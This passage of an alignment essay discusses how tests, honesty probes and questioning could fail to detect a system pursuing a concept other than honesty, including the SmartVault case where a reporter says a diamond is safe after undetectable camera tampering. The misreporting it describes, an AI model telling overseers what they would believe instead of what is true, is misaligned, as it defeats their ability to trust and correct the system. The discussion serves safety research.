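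AlphaZero has more protection against this than the agents in that game. When its search reaches the end of a game, the rules decide who has won, and self-play exposes it to many of the situations its own choices lead to. The reply is therefore convincing for AlphaZero in ordinary chess, but less so for a system that acts in unfamiliar situations and has no fixed rules to check its plans against.

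Researchers could test how far this protection goes by finding legal positions in which following one of the mined concept vectors leads to a loss, then checking which moves the network chooses with and without search. If the network still followed the concept without search, the concept would have some influence independent of winning. This would not show that the concept is a final goal, because the network might just be wrong about which move wins.

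### What tests and probes could miss

In the example with 100,000 drafts, suppose that reviewers check 1,000 drafts at random. The chance that they see none of the 100 on which the two concepts disagree is about

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

They would need to check roughly 3,000 to bring this chance down to 5%. Checking the drafts that the system ranks highest would be much more efficient, since the first one would reveal the problem. But this works only if the system ranks drafts in the test as it would in real use and reviewers can recognize a dishonest draft.

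A probe could also miss the problem. Researchers who trained a probe to detect honesty on 1,000 random drafts could expect the system's quantity and honesty to disagree on about one of them. The probe might learn to read the system's quantity instead and still be right 99.9% of the time, which would lead the researchers to conclude that the system tracks honesty.

The system might also have both concepts. It would need the human concept of honesty to understand a request for an honest report, even if it used the other concept to choose between drafts. A probe for honesty could then be perfectly accurate and still not show what the system pursues. Researchers would learn more by changing the system's activations along the direction that represents honesty. If its choices stayed the same, they would have reason to think something else was guiding those choices, even if they had no name for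 it.

Asking the system can also fail, as Christiano and colleagues illustrate with SmartVault. They imagine training a part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply correct answers only for simple situations, and at least two kinds of reporter would learn to give those answers. One translates what the AI's model represents into human terms, and the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both score perfectly in training, but if a thief has tampered with the camera in a way that no person could detect, the second reports that the diamond is safe.

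Christiano and colleagues consider whether training could favor the translator because it is simpler. The other reporter has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator only needs a mapping between human concepts and the AI's. But the translation gets longer as the AI's model grows larger and less like ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Past some point the translator is more complicated, and a preference for simplicity would then work against honest answers in the systems whose concepts differ most from human ones.

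Christiano and colleagues constructed this theoretical counterexample because they want a method that works in the worst case. It shows that simplicity can't guarantee honest answers, but not that real systems usually fail to give them. They think ordinary training on easy questions might be enough to produce honest answers.
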